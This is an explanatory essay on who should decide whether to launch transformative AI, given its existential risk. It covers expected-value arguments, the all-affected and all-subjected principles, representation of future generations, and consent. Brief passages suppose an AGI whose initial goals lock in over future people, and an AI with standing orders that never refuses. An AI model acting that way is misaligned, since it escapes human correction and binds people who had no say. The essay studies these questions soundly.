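# Whose preferences should govern the risks of transformative AI, and whether present people can bind future generations

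## The decision about transformative AI and the people it affects

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it. If one of them succeeds and the system serves people well, those alive today could live far longer and better than anyone before them. If it goes wrong, everyone could die, or humanity could be permanently stuck in a much worse condition than it might have reached. People disagree about whether that risk is worth taking, whose wishes and interests should count in the decision, and how far people alive now may decide for future generations.

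### Transformative AI and existential risk

The comparison with the two revolutions comes from Karnofsky (2016). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains what the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, meant by transformative AI as it prepared to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky conceded that the comparison left a lot to judgment, and added a more detailed test that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could, unaided, do everything that human scientists do in developing another technology that then drives a transition of that size. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what the human workers cost. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition by itself.

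Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to set a lower bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Some economists have since raised the bar. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define transformative AI as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help, which they consider a somewhat higher bar than AGI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. This ambiguity does little harm to the ethical argument, but most of the argument about gambling with humanity's future concerns systems strong enough both to lengthen lives and to threaten extinction. A leap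 in surveillance could count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition without doing either.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Growiec and Prettner adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and include cases in which humans survive but can never escape a drastically inferior state. The catastrophe probability, p, is narrower because it measures only the chance that launching transformative AI kills everyone. People often call it p(doom), though Growiec and Prettner note that quoted estimates of p(doom) typically refer to human extinction at any point in this century.

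By late 2026 developers were reporting progress towards the first of Karnofsky's conditions, AI that does science unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, with humans "still central" to the work. Chen's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that the company hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

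### A gamble on every option

Not building transformative AI also carries risks, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. A superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths. It might also protect humanity from other dangers, such as new weapons, which Bostrom expects to grow during any delay.

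Several writers have compared building AGI to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison. Without surgery, the patient has perhaps several months to live, with a small risk of death accumulating each day. He may die during the operation, but if he survives, he gains many more years in better health. A sensible patient might well choose surgery. The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

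The retort is true of everyone now alive, but the surgery comparison leaves out two differences. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, while launching transformative AI risks everyone's. Ordinary death also takes people one at a time while others replace them, whereas a failed launch could kill everyone at once, with no one left to replace them. How much the second difference matters depends on who counts, a question Bostrom says he set aside by considering only people who already exist.

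In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but it is sound within limits. It adds the options of launching later and launching with more or less care, but it changes the nature of the choice less. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that nobody can bring the risks down to precisely zero. Some chance of catastrophe therefore remains on every path that ends in a launch.

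The phrase "the decision" is also a simplification. Bostrom grants that transformative AI may come through a long series of releases and improvements rather than a single launch, and that nobody fully controls the timing.

The standard way to compare gambles is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Bostrom's simplest example measures value in years of life. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone at once with probability p, and the only alternative is never to launch, then launching gives more expected years whenever

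(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any p below about 97%. At a p of 10%, the expected figure is 1,260 years against 40.

Almost nobody would actually get this average. People would get either no more years or something on the order of 1,400, and it is far from obvious that a person offered such a bet should go by the average. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. The flip would leave their expected years unchanged, so their refusal shows that they give extra weight to the bad outcome. His fuller model of when to launch allows for this extra weight, and for safety work that lowers p over time.

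### Five groups of people affected

The 97% figure applies to the average person now alive. Others also have a stake, and they differ in whether they exist yet, whether they ever will, and whether anyone could ask them what they prefer.

- The few who decide: the heads of the leading AI companies, and the officials who could slow or stop them. They would die in a catastrophe like everybody else, but they stand to gain more than others from a success. Bostrom mentions profit and glory.
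- Other people now alive: some eight billion people, whose interests pull apart. Someone old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Someone young and comfortable can afford to wait.
- People who will be born whatever is chosen: most plainly, children already on the way. Some of those conceived over the next few years belong here too, if the choice makes no difference to when their parents conceive them and any catastrophe comes after their birth.
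- Contingent people: those who will exist on some of the options now open and not on others. Everyone who would have been born after a catastrophe is one of them. So are many people who would live in a future without one, because a change in the economy alters who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child.
- AI systems that might have interests: nobody has established that any machine does or could. Bostrom puts "digital minds with moral status" on a list of what he calls arcane considerations, which he thinks relevant and important but leaves out of his model.

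The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Nearly all the AI systems that might one day have interests are also contingent, since they will exist only if someone builds them. The further ahead one looks, the fewer people there are who will be born regardless of the decision. A decision this large would affect almost everyone's life within a few years, so before long nearly every new child would be a contingent person.

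### Preferences, interests and prospects

Even for one living person, it is not obvious whether to count her interests, meaning what would be good for her, or her preferences, meaning what she wants to happen. Bostrom gives the case of an old person with a beloved grandchild. An early launch is better for her own prospects, because she may not live to see a late one. But she may prefer a later and safer launch because her grandchild has decades to spare. What people say they want can also differ from their interests because they misjudge the risks or adjust their answers to suit the people around them. So an opinion poll and a calculation of life expectancy could give opposite results for the same population, even if both were done correctly.

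People who do not exist yet raise a deeper problem. In two possible futures, everyone now alive lives equally well and dies at 80. In the first, humanity carries on for thousands of generations. In the second, no more children are born, nobody minds, and the last person dies in about 80 years. On the person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. The second future is then no worse, because it is worse for nobody. On the impersonal view, good lives add value even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed, so the second future is an enormous loss. Likewise, the words "everyone dies" describe much the same fate for the living in Yudkowsky and Soares's title as in Bostrom's retort, but very different fates for humanity.

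Bostrom's version of the person-affecting view is narrower than the general idea because it counts only people who already exist. Someone could hold that only particular people matter and still count children who will be born regardless of the decision, since things can go better or worse for them too.

Another disagreement is over whether to judge gambles ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by their possible outcomes. Suppose a lottery kills one person in ten, while another gamble has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Both give each person a 10% risk of death, so they are the same ex ante. They differ greatly ex post, because the lottery always leaves nine tenths of humanity alive, while the other gamble leaves either everyone or no one. Ordinary mortality resembles the lottery and a launch that might kill everyone resembles the other gamble, so a method based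 only on individual prospects treats them as interchangeable. People disagree about whether this is a flaw in the method.

### Three questions, and how they limit one another

The decision about transformative AI raises three questions. Who has standing, meaning a claim to have their interests counted or to have a say? How should conflicting preferences and interests be combined into one choice? What may people alive now settle for those who come later?

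These questions are hard to answer separately because the answers affect one another. Leaving out people who have no standing can change the result enormously. In Bostrom's example, each living person has 40 years left without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that for each living person there will be a hundred later people who live 80 years each if humanity survives, whether or not anyone launches. Never launching then yields 40 + 8,000 years per living person, and launching yields (1 − p) × (1,400 + 8,000), where p is the probability that launching causes extinction. Counting the later people is enough to lower the highest acceptable p from 97% to about 14%.

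Counting later people does not always favour caution. If a successful launch lengthens their lives in the same proportion as present people's, the threshold returns to 97%, because never launching would deprive both groups of the same proportional gain. If the alternative is a perfectly safe launch after everyone now alive has died, later people get their long lives either way, and the acceptable p falls below 0.5%. These are toy figures that leave out every other danger, but they show why two people who agree about p and both go by expected value can disagree about whether to launch.

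Who has standing also limits how preferences can be combined. Living people can vote, bargain or refuse. Contingent people, whose existence depends on the decision, cannot be asked before it is made, and asking only those who later exist would leave out everyone whose existence it prevented. A rule based on votes therefore excludes them, whatever anyone thinks of their claims. A rule based on interests could include them, but only if living people estimate what their lives would be like. The same applies to AI systems that nobody has built yet.

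What one generation may settle for the next also depends on standing. If later people have no claim, nothing done now can wrong them, and there is no limit on what may be settled for them. If they do have a claim, much depends on whether they could undo the choice. People who inherit a policy they dislike can repeal it, so they eventually get a say. Later people get no such say under a lock-in, a state of the world that nobody can change for a very long time, or after an extinction, which would prevent them from being born. In both cases, the only consideration they will ever receive is whatever the people deciding now choose to give.

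## Who has standing, and what standing entitles them to

A person may be entitled to have her interests counted without being entitled to a say, such as a vote, a veto or a seat in the negotiations. Writers often show that future generations' interests count, then assume this settles whether those generations should have a say.

A person's interests can count even if she has no say in a decision. A hospital that ignored a baby's interests would wrong her, but nobody proposes to let her vote. The same is often true of foreigners. A government that lets a factory poison a river should care about the people across the border who drink from it, yet few would conclude that those people should vote in its elections. Unlike babies, however, foreigners could use a vote, so excluding them needs a different justification. Unborn people are like babies in being unable to vote, but nobody yet knows who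 they will be. Having a say also doesn't guarantee that a person's interests count, since a permanent minority can vote in every election and lose them all.

People's interests can therefore give them a strong claim without giving them a vote. Düvel and Schmidt (2026), in *The obligation to long-term governance*, argue that people who cannot yet vote have, or will have, basic rights that matter for democratic decisions now. Some slow-moving problems threaten those rights, and sometimes only sustained government action can protect them. Where such action is feasible and proportionate, they argue, a liberal democracy must take it, even if that limits present voters' freedom to do as they like. This duty falls on the state and gives nobody a vote. Düvel and Schmidt assume, without arguing for it, that future people have rights, and they focus on problems that appear mainly after 20 years or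 more. AI may cause problems sooner, but their argument also covers children, and a child born in 2026 will be too young to vote until the 2040s.

### The all-affected principle

Democracy is rule by the people, but people cannot vote on who "the people" are without first settling who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One proposed solution is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision, and no one else, should have a say in it (Valentini, *Who Should Decide?*).

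The political theorist Robert Goodin took the principle further than most of its supporters had, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). His argument, which Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs and criticises in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Whose interests it actually affects depends on which option wins.
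3. Which option wins can depend on who votes, so nobody can draw up the list of voters beforehand by looking at actual effects.
4. The list should therefore include everyone whom any of the options could affect.
5. Money or time spent on one purpose could have gone to any other, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone.

Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost everyone on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made. He admitted this was impractical and suggested looking for the nearest workable approximation.

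A laboratory's decision to launch transformative AI illustrates the middle steps. If only people whose situation actually changes are entitled to vote on the launch, the electorate depends on the result. All eight billion people on Earth were entitled to vote if the launch goes ahead, but nobody was if it doesn't, because life carries on as before. Goodin's fourth step removes this absurdity, because everyone could gain or lose by a launch whether or not it happens.

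Critics find the last step hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that poor people in South Asia would then count as affected when someone buys a candy bar, since the buyer could have sent them the money. Anyone who had to include all such people in every decision could hardly run her own life. But the case for giving people worldwide a say in the launch does not need this step, because an event that might kill everyone, or multiply their lifespans, affects everyone under any definition of "affected."

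It is less clear what having a say would involve. The Encyclopedia gives the example of acid rain drifting from the United States into Canada. If Canada can bargain over the pollution fairly and effectively, Canadians arguably have their say without voting in American elections. Governments could bargain over a launch in the same way, but they would have to do it in advance because extinction, unlike acid rain, would leave nobody to compensate.

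If it came to a vote, some would want to weight it by what each person has at stake. Writing about ordinary politics in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2007) suggests measuring a person's stake by the largest difference in value, for her, between the possible outcomes. On Bostrom's figures, a successful launch would give anyone about 1,400 more years and a failed one would give them none, so a woman of 90 has as much at stake as a boy of ten. Weighting by stakes would therefore come close to one person, one vote, even though the two of them might well want opposite things, since the boy has more time to wait for a safer launch.

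A worldwide vote is presumably impossible, which makes the principle much less helpful. Lagerspetz objects that it provides no guidance on which smaller group should decide instead. A vote of all Americans would include far more of the affected people than a meeting of a company's board, but it might also favour American interests. Tännsjö even says that if some of the affected must be left out, it might be better to include none of them. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin offers a compromise in which distant foreigners would vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. A law on when companies may launch transformative AI would be an obvious candidate.

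None of this gives later generations a vote. Tännsjö sets out an argument against the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. The argument is that political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle is wrong, or at least utopian. Lagerspetz avoids this conclusion by restricting the principle to competent adults, which excludes children and the unborn. Tännsjö instead denies that we affect people in the distant future at all, because nearly all of them will owe their existence to the decisions in question. There is a large, separate dispute over whether a decision can harm someone who would not exist without it. If Tännsjö is right, the principle survives, but only because later people have no relevant stake in our decisions.

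He does not infer that we may treat future generations however we like. He thinks burying nuclear waste carelessly may be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. He concludes that adding up voters' interests is the wrong model of democracy for such questions, and that people should vote for what they believe is right. That would change a vote on launching AI considerably. A dying woman, for example, might vote to launch at once if asked what would be best for her, but to wait if asked what would be right.

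### The all-subjected principle

The main rival solution to the boundary problem gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds, regardless of how much it affects them. On this view, a government that can make people obey, by force if necessary, takes away some of their control over their own lives, and they can keep a share of that control only by taking part in the government's decisions. Lagerspetz finds the idea in Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature too.

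People can be subject to a law that hardly affects them. Lagerspetz remarks that many Finnish laws impose duties he is in no position either to obey or to break. People can also be harmed by a decision that does not bind them, as Canadians are by acid rain. Launching an AI system is more like acid rain, because the company gives nobody an order. On the all-subjected principle, the launch itself therefore entitles nobody to a say, not even the people it might kill.

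A law against launching would be different. Goodin observes in his 2024 chapter that states already claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for piracy, terrorism and counterfeiting their currency, and he thinks those foreigners should have a vote on such laws. A state that banned dangerous AI development everywhere would bind everyone in the world, including people who never intended to break the ban. The principle would then support a worldwide vote on banning AI but no vote on launching it, which is hard to accept as a complete account of who should have a say. Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* finds neither principle satisfactory. It argues that we have to settle three questions together: whom decisions apply to, who takes part in making them and which issues they may cover.

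The all-subjected principle does cover one kind of launch. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention the possibility that an artificial general intelligence becomes so powerful that its initial goals stay in force for a very long time. (This is Andreas Schmidt, not the Schmidt who writes with Düvel.) People living under such a system would plainly be its subjects, and most of them would not have been born when somebody chose its goals.

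### Whether the living can rule the unborn

Some political theorists deny that one generation can subject another to its rule if the two never meet. Schmidt and Barrett report that Ludvig Beckman denies it because future people can repeal or change any law we pass. If so, the all-subjected principle gives future people no standing in decisions about ordinary law.

The Mediated Subjection View is an attempt to explain how the dead can rule the living. Suppose head office forbids toilet breaks outside fixed hours, and a line manager enforces the ban. Head office rules the workers even if it never speaks to them, because the line manager treats its instructions as a reason to act and can make the workers comply. Dead lawmakers can rule the living in the same way, because they meant their laws to guide later people, and later judges and police treat those laws as reasons for action and can enforce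 them. Influence alone is not enough. The designer of the QWERTY keyboard has shaped how people type ever since, but he never commanded anyone to use it.

One objection is that our laws cannot be valid for people in the future. Officials decide what counts as law in their own time by tests they accept, so we can no more make our statutes valid for our descendants than we can make the Code of Hammurabi invalid for the Babylonians. Defenders of the Mediated Subjection View agree that living officials must accept the test. But the test may be whether a rule agrees with a document written centuries ago, in which case the officials are following the instructions of the people who wrote it. The officials could all stop, but so could every line manager in a company, and head office still has authority as long as they don't. Stopping would also be disruptive, because people build contracts, careers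 and further laws on the rules they inherit.

A more practical objection is that the dead cannot enforce anything, since they can't arrest offenders or dismiss a judge who ignores them. But enforcement also depends on the people who wrote the law and defined the powers of the officers who enforce it, and those people may be long dead. An executor, for example, carries out a will even though the person who made it can no longer dismiss him.

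The remaining objection is that the unborn cannot have obligations, since otherwise we would have to say that they comply with our tax laws by not existing. The defenders accept this and claim only that people become subject to old laws once they are born and officials start applying those laws to them.

These replies show that the dead can rule the living, to a degree that depends on how hard their laws are to change. But the last reply requires extending the all-subjected principle. The people concerned are not yet subject to anything when the decision is made, so the principle gives them standing only if it covers everyone whom a decision *will* bind. That extension seems reasonable, since nobody thinks a law passed during a person's infancy is none of her business.

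Most of the ways transformative AI might affect later people, such as by changing the economy, would shape their lives without commanding them. Laws about AI would bind them only weakly if later officials could repeal those laws. The philosopher Axel Gosseries doubts that one generation can enforce its laws on the next. He allowed an exception for "intelligent time bombs", devices that could react to events after their makers' deaths, but dismissed them as far-fetched. An AI system with standing orders and the means to carry them out would be such a device, and unlike a person given the same orders, it might never refuse.

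These theories offer little guidance on whether AI systems could themselves have standing. Schmidt and Barrett mention digital minds mainly to show how many beings the future might hold. They cite estimates of about 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth, and of 10^18 to 10^45 given some chance of space settlement or digital life. They add that longtermists, who think we should give great weight to the distant future, do not typically aim to create such minds. If a machine did have interests, the all-affected principle would apply to it as it does to anyone else. Unlike an infant, who has interests but cannot argue or vote, a machine might be able to do both and yet have no interests for a say to protect.

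### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Even if later people cannot have a say, somebody could speak for them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks the need is urgent because each generation is always tempted to exploit those after it, a problem he calls the "tyranny of the contemporary". *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (Gardiner 2022) illustrates it with a simple model in which generations never overlap. Each generation cares only about its own time, and can affect later generations but not earlier ones. Each can also do things that benefit it modestly now but severely harm later generations. Each will then do them, and the harms accumulate, so the fourth generation suffers from the choices of three predecessors.

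Gardiner regards this as a threat comparable to dictatorship or the tyranny of the majority, and thinks institutions should exist to prevent it. He would reject any ethical theory that permitted clear cases of it. He also thinks people have a motive to describe problems in ways that hide it. Analysts usually present climate change as a conflict between nations that each want the others to cut emissions. In doing so, they tacitly assume that each government looks after its own citizens' descendants. People who describe AI as a race between companies or countries often make the same assumption.

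Gardiner's model only partly fits the launch of transformative AI. The benefits to the generation that launches it could be enormous, rather than modest as in the model, and that generation would die too if things went wrong. Its members therefore have selfish reasons to be careful, which Gardiner's generations lack. But those reasons would lead them to reduce the risk only as far as was worthwhile for themselves, ignoring whatever humanity might lose after their deaths. The model fits better where present people use AI to get rich and leave a dangerous or badly governed world behind.

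Gardiner's remedy is a global constitutional convention for future generations, which would recommend new institutions but not run them. He wants it to consider a very broad range of threats and to aim for permanent bodies with standing authority. People expected to live in different periods, over centuries and probably millennia, would have separate representatives. He leaves open how the convention would come about. Another philosopher, Anja Karnein, would limit such institutions to threats above a high threshold of harm. Gardiner objects that this would let a generation squander what it ought to pass on. Their disagreement doesn't matter for existential risk, since extinction would exceed any such threshold.

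Existing institutions are far more modest. In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner who can advise public bodies, review what they do and make recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation needs a good reason and must publish its response, but the commissioner cannot overrule it. The Act's duties fall on public bodies, so they would not apply to a private AI company. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which studies long-range questions and replies to the government's report on the future, but does not normally handle bills. The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, which sets out principles and commitments but has no legal force.

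Such offices also depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 but let the post lapse after one term. Hungary created an independent one in 2008 and merged the office into its general ombudsman's a few years later.

Alemanno (2024) judges in *Protecting Future People's Future* that the promises to future generations remain unfulfilled. He cites a count in which 81 of 196 constitutions mention future generations, and about 32 of those 81 impose a duty towards them. In his view, writing future generations into law and setting up scattered new bodies will not be enough unless all public authorities take the long term into account.

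### Proxies whom nobody can dismiss

Representatives normally get their authority from the people they represent, who choose them and can remove them, but unborn people can do neither. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy reviews this problem in *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. He adds that we know little about what future people will want, and that they will surely disagree among themselves. Karnein worries that self-appointed spokesmen will use future people to advance their own agendas, since nobody can contradict them.

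González-Ricoy considers these difficulties serious but not fatal, and describes several looser ideas of representation. First, someone might represent future people because a relevant audience, such as a court or an international organisation, accepts her in that role. This explains how she gets a hearing, but the audience is made up of present people, who may accept someone who serves future people badly. Second, a representative might share future people's interests, as the young arguably do. Those interests overlap only partly on when to launch AI. Young people can wait longer than the old for a safe launch, but not for centuries, whereas people born in three hundred years lose nothing by a delay of two hundred. Third, an independent expert might act as future people would in her place, which assumes that she can work out what they would do.

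An older reply compares the proxy to a trustee. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of posterity, and pointed out that lawyers and trustees already act for the dead and for descendants not yet born. Tännsjö finds the comparison unconvincing in a discussion of democracy, because the unborn still cannot hold their representatives responsible. He is right that they cannot, but others can do it for them. A court, for example, can remove a trustee who cheats an unborn grandchild. Supervised trusteeship is a sensible way to make sure that somebody counts future people's interests, but it does not give them a say. Lagerspetz similarly holds that such surrogates may improve the moral quality of decisions but do not allow the people they speak for to participate.

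A court can supervise a trustee because the trust has terms, but "protect future generations" would be poor terms for a decision about transformative AI. Even a proxy who considered only later people's expected years of life could in good faith oppose any risk if she thought the alternative was a safe launch later, or accept a very high risk if she thought the alternative was no launch ever. A proxy with a narrower mandate, such as preventing extinction or keeping later people free to change course, would be easier to supervise, but whoever wrote the mandate would already have made much of the decision.

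### Whether concern for the far future conflicts with democracy

Schmidt and Barrett ask whether a government would be acting undemocratically if it gave great weight to the distant future even though present voters didn't care much about it. Their subject is institutional longtermism, the view that we should often give significant weight to very long-term effects when we judge institutions.

The conflict looks sharpest over legitimacy, a government's right to rule. On common theories, a government has that right only if the governed consent to it, its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure, or it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Policies meant to benefit people a thousand years from now may fail all of these tests. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government should give less weight to the future because its citizens do.

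Schmidt and Barrett consider several ways to resolve the conflict between present and future people. The easiest is that there may be less conflict than it seems. Extinction threatens the living too, and they cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought that the law should protect future people much more than it does. That is encouraging, though agreeing with a survey question is much easier than giving up a cure for ageing might be.

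Another response appeals to the size of the stakes. Ross Mittiga has argued that governments can legitimately use emergency powers when enough is at risk, and that climate change may amount to a continuing emergency. John Halstead claims that nearly all major theories of democracy imply that we should set aside democratic procedures when the stakes are very high and something else would work better. Schmidt and Barrett are wary of the emergency argument. They think most theorists would deny that a government can make itself legitimate by doing enough good, and that a permanent state of emergency is itself a route to long-lasting tyranny. A further problem with AI is that both sides could use the argument. Someone convinced that a launch would probably kill everyone could use it to bypass voters and stop the launch, while someone impressed by 62 million deaths a year could use it to go ahead.

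The most radical response is that governments owe legitimacy to future people as well. Tyler John argues that the reasons we demand legitimacy from rulers, whether coercion or domination, also apply between generations. Beckman again replies that we cannot rule people who are free to repeal our laws. If John is right, a democracy that ignores later generations already falls short of its own ideal, and representing them would help correct this. But it is unclear how a state could justify itself to people who cannot answer, except by asking what they would have agreed to.

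Schmidt and Barrett are more confident on the practical side, concluding that longtermism is more likely to strengthen the case for democracy than to weaken it. They argue that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records and that free societies are less likely to lock in contested values permanently. They also cite the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals. Scores on the index correlate strongly with democracy. This evidence is suggestive at best. Most rich countries are democracies, so wealth may explain part of the correlation. González-Ricoy's examples of policies on which democracies do better are forest preservation, sound public finances and early schooling. Governments can see and correct their mistakes in these areas, but might not be able to after a failed launch of transformative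 AI.

Another question is who would judge best. The Condorcet jury theorem implies that a large group deciding by majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members, if they judge independently and each is right more often than not. Some conclude that experts should decide hard questions about the distant future, because ordinary voters would be right no more than half the time. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that experts may be hardly better than anyone else at such questions, in which case a varied crowd would be the safer judge. But adding voters does not help if nobody does better than chance, and nobody has yet had the launch of a transformative AI system to learn from.

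## Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

Having a say usually means taking part in a collective decision and possibly losing, whereas a person whose consent is required can veto the decision. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however many other people think the operation is a good idea. Some critics of the AI companies think that launching a system that might kill everyone requires this kind of consent, and that nobody has given it.

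### Russian roulette and heart surgery

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that governments that let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). He believes that the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the danger and that it is up to world leaders to act together, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy had gone further in a 2023 magazine article, "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette".

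The odds in the comparison are similar to those some AI company leaders have given. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers fires about 17% of the time. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of doom of about 10–25% in interviews and have continued to build AI.

Bostrom proposed heart surgery as a better comparison than Russian roulette, with Hunt, Yampolskiy and some earlier remarks of Russell's in mind. Surgery captures what people might gain from an AI launch, which roulette leaves out, but Russell was objecting to whose lives are put at risk. A comparable surgeon would operate on a whole village overnight, without asking, using a procedure that will either cure everyone or kill everyone. Some of the old and sick might thank him afterwards, while other villagers would have waited for a better surgeon.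 He would still be guilty of operating without consent, though good odds might reduce his sentence.

A commenter on the version Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide. This is a little unfair, because a doctor can estimate a patient's chances without deciding for her, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Still, in his abstract he describes high catastrophe probabilities as "often worth accepting" without saying who is supposed to accept them.

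The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) offers a different case in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would say no.

This case, like roulette, offers almost nothing in return for the risk, so Bostrom could fairly object to it too. But suppose one of the relatives is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side. Jumping might now be sensible, and the sick man may beg the driver to do it. The driver still ought to ask the other two. If one refuses, it is far from obvious that the driver may jump anyway, even if jumping would raise the average life expectancy in the car.

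### Asking everyone

If putting a person's life at risk requires her actual consent, then each of eight billion people can veto the launch of transformative AI, and somebody will certainly do so. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, but he admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he thinks is "a bit much".

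AI is one of many technologies that impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Driving a car, for example, endangers pedestrians. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. He found no natural place to draw the line. If any chance at all is enough, nobody may run a railway or a mine. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has added that informed consent comes from medicine, where one patient can refuse a treatment without preventing the next from accepting it. If a risk shared by everyone required the same consent, one person's refusal would decide for all.

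Pausing AI development also imposes risks that nobody has consented to. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might push AI work into secret military projects or towards less cooperative countries. Enforcing it might require a control apparatus that nudges the world towards totalitarianism. It might also prolong people's exposure to dangers from existing AI that a more advanced system could have reduced. If every person could veto any policy that exposes her to some risk, a pause could be vetoed too, and no policy would be left.

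The usual answer is that imposing a risk differs from failing to remove one. This seems right for a company that decides not to build superintelligence, which doesn't kill the people who die of old age. It is less convincing for a government that stops everyone else from building it, just as a state that banned a cancer drug couldn't claim merely to have failed to help the patients who then died. So if actual consent is required, developers fairly clearly may not build superintelligence, but it is much less clear whether governments may ban it.

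Nozick considered allowing some risky activities if the people responsible compensate their victims. For a launch, that compensation would have to come in advance. Hansson makes a more promising proposal in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). Each person starts with a right not to be put at risk by others, but others may override that right if her exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. For example, I may drive past your house because you may drive past mine and we are both better off than we would be without cars.

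A launch lacks this reciprocity, since a few companies would endanger billions of people who pose no comparable danger to them. Those people would have to receive benefits in return, and whether everyone's prospects improve depends on who would get the medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions out of his paper. Applying Hansson's test would require considering them. A developer that wanted to rely on fair exchange would need to commit credibly to sharing the cures before it took the risk.

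As a fallback, Häggström proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a reasonable demand, but "consent" is the wrong word, because someone who votes against building it and loses has not consented. If overruling that person is legitimate, it must be because the procedure was fair.

### What people would agree to

Doctors sometimes act without a patient's actual consent. They operate on an unconscious man who would otherwise die within the hour, assuming he would agree if he could speak. Someone might defend launching transformative AI in the same way, by saying that people would agree if they understood what they stood to gain.

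The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The doctors' real justification for operating on the unconscious man is that the operation is good for him and they can't ask him. Humanity, however, can be asked. A doctor has to ask a conscious patient, and she may refuse an operation that would almost certainly save her life, for religious reasons or for no reason she cares to give.

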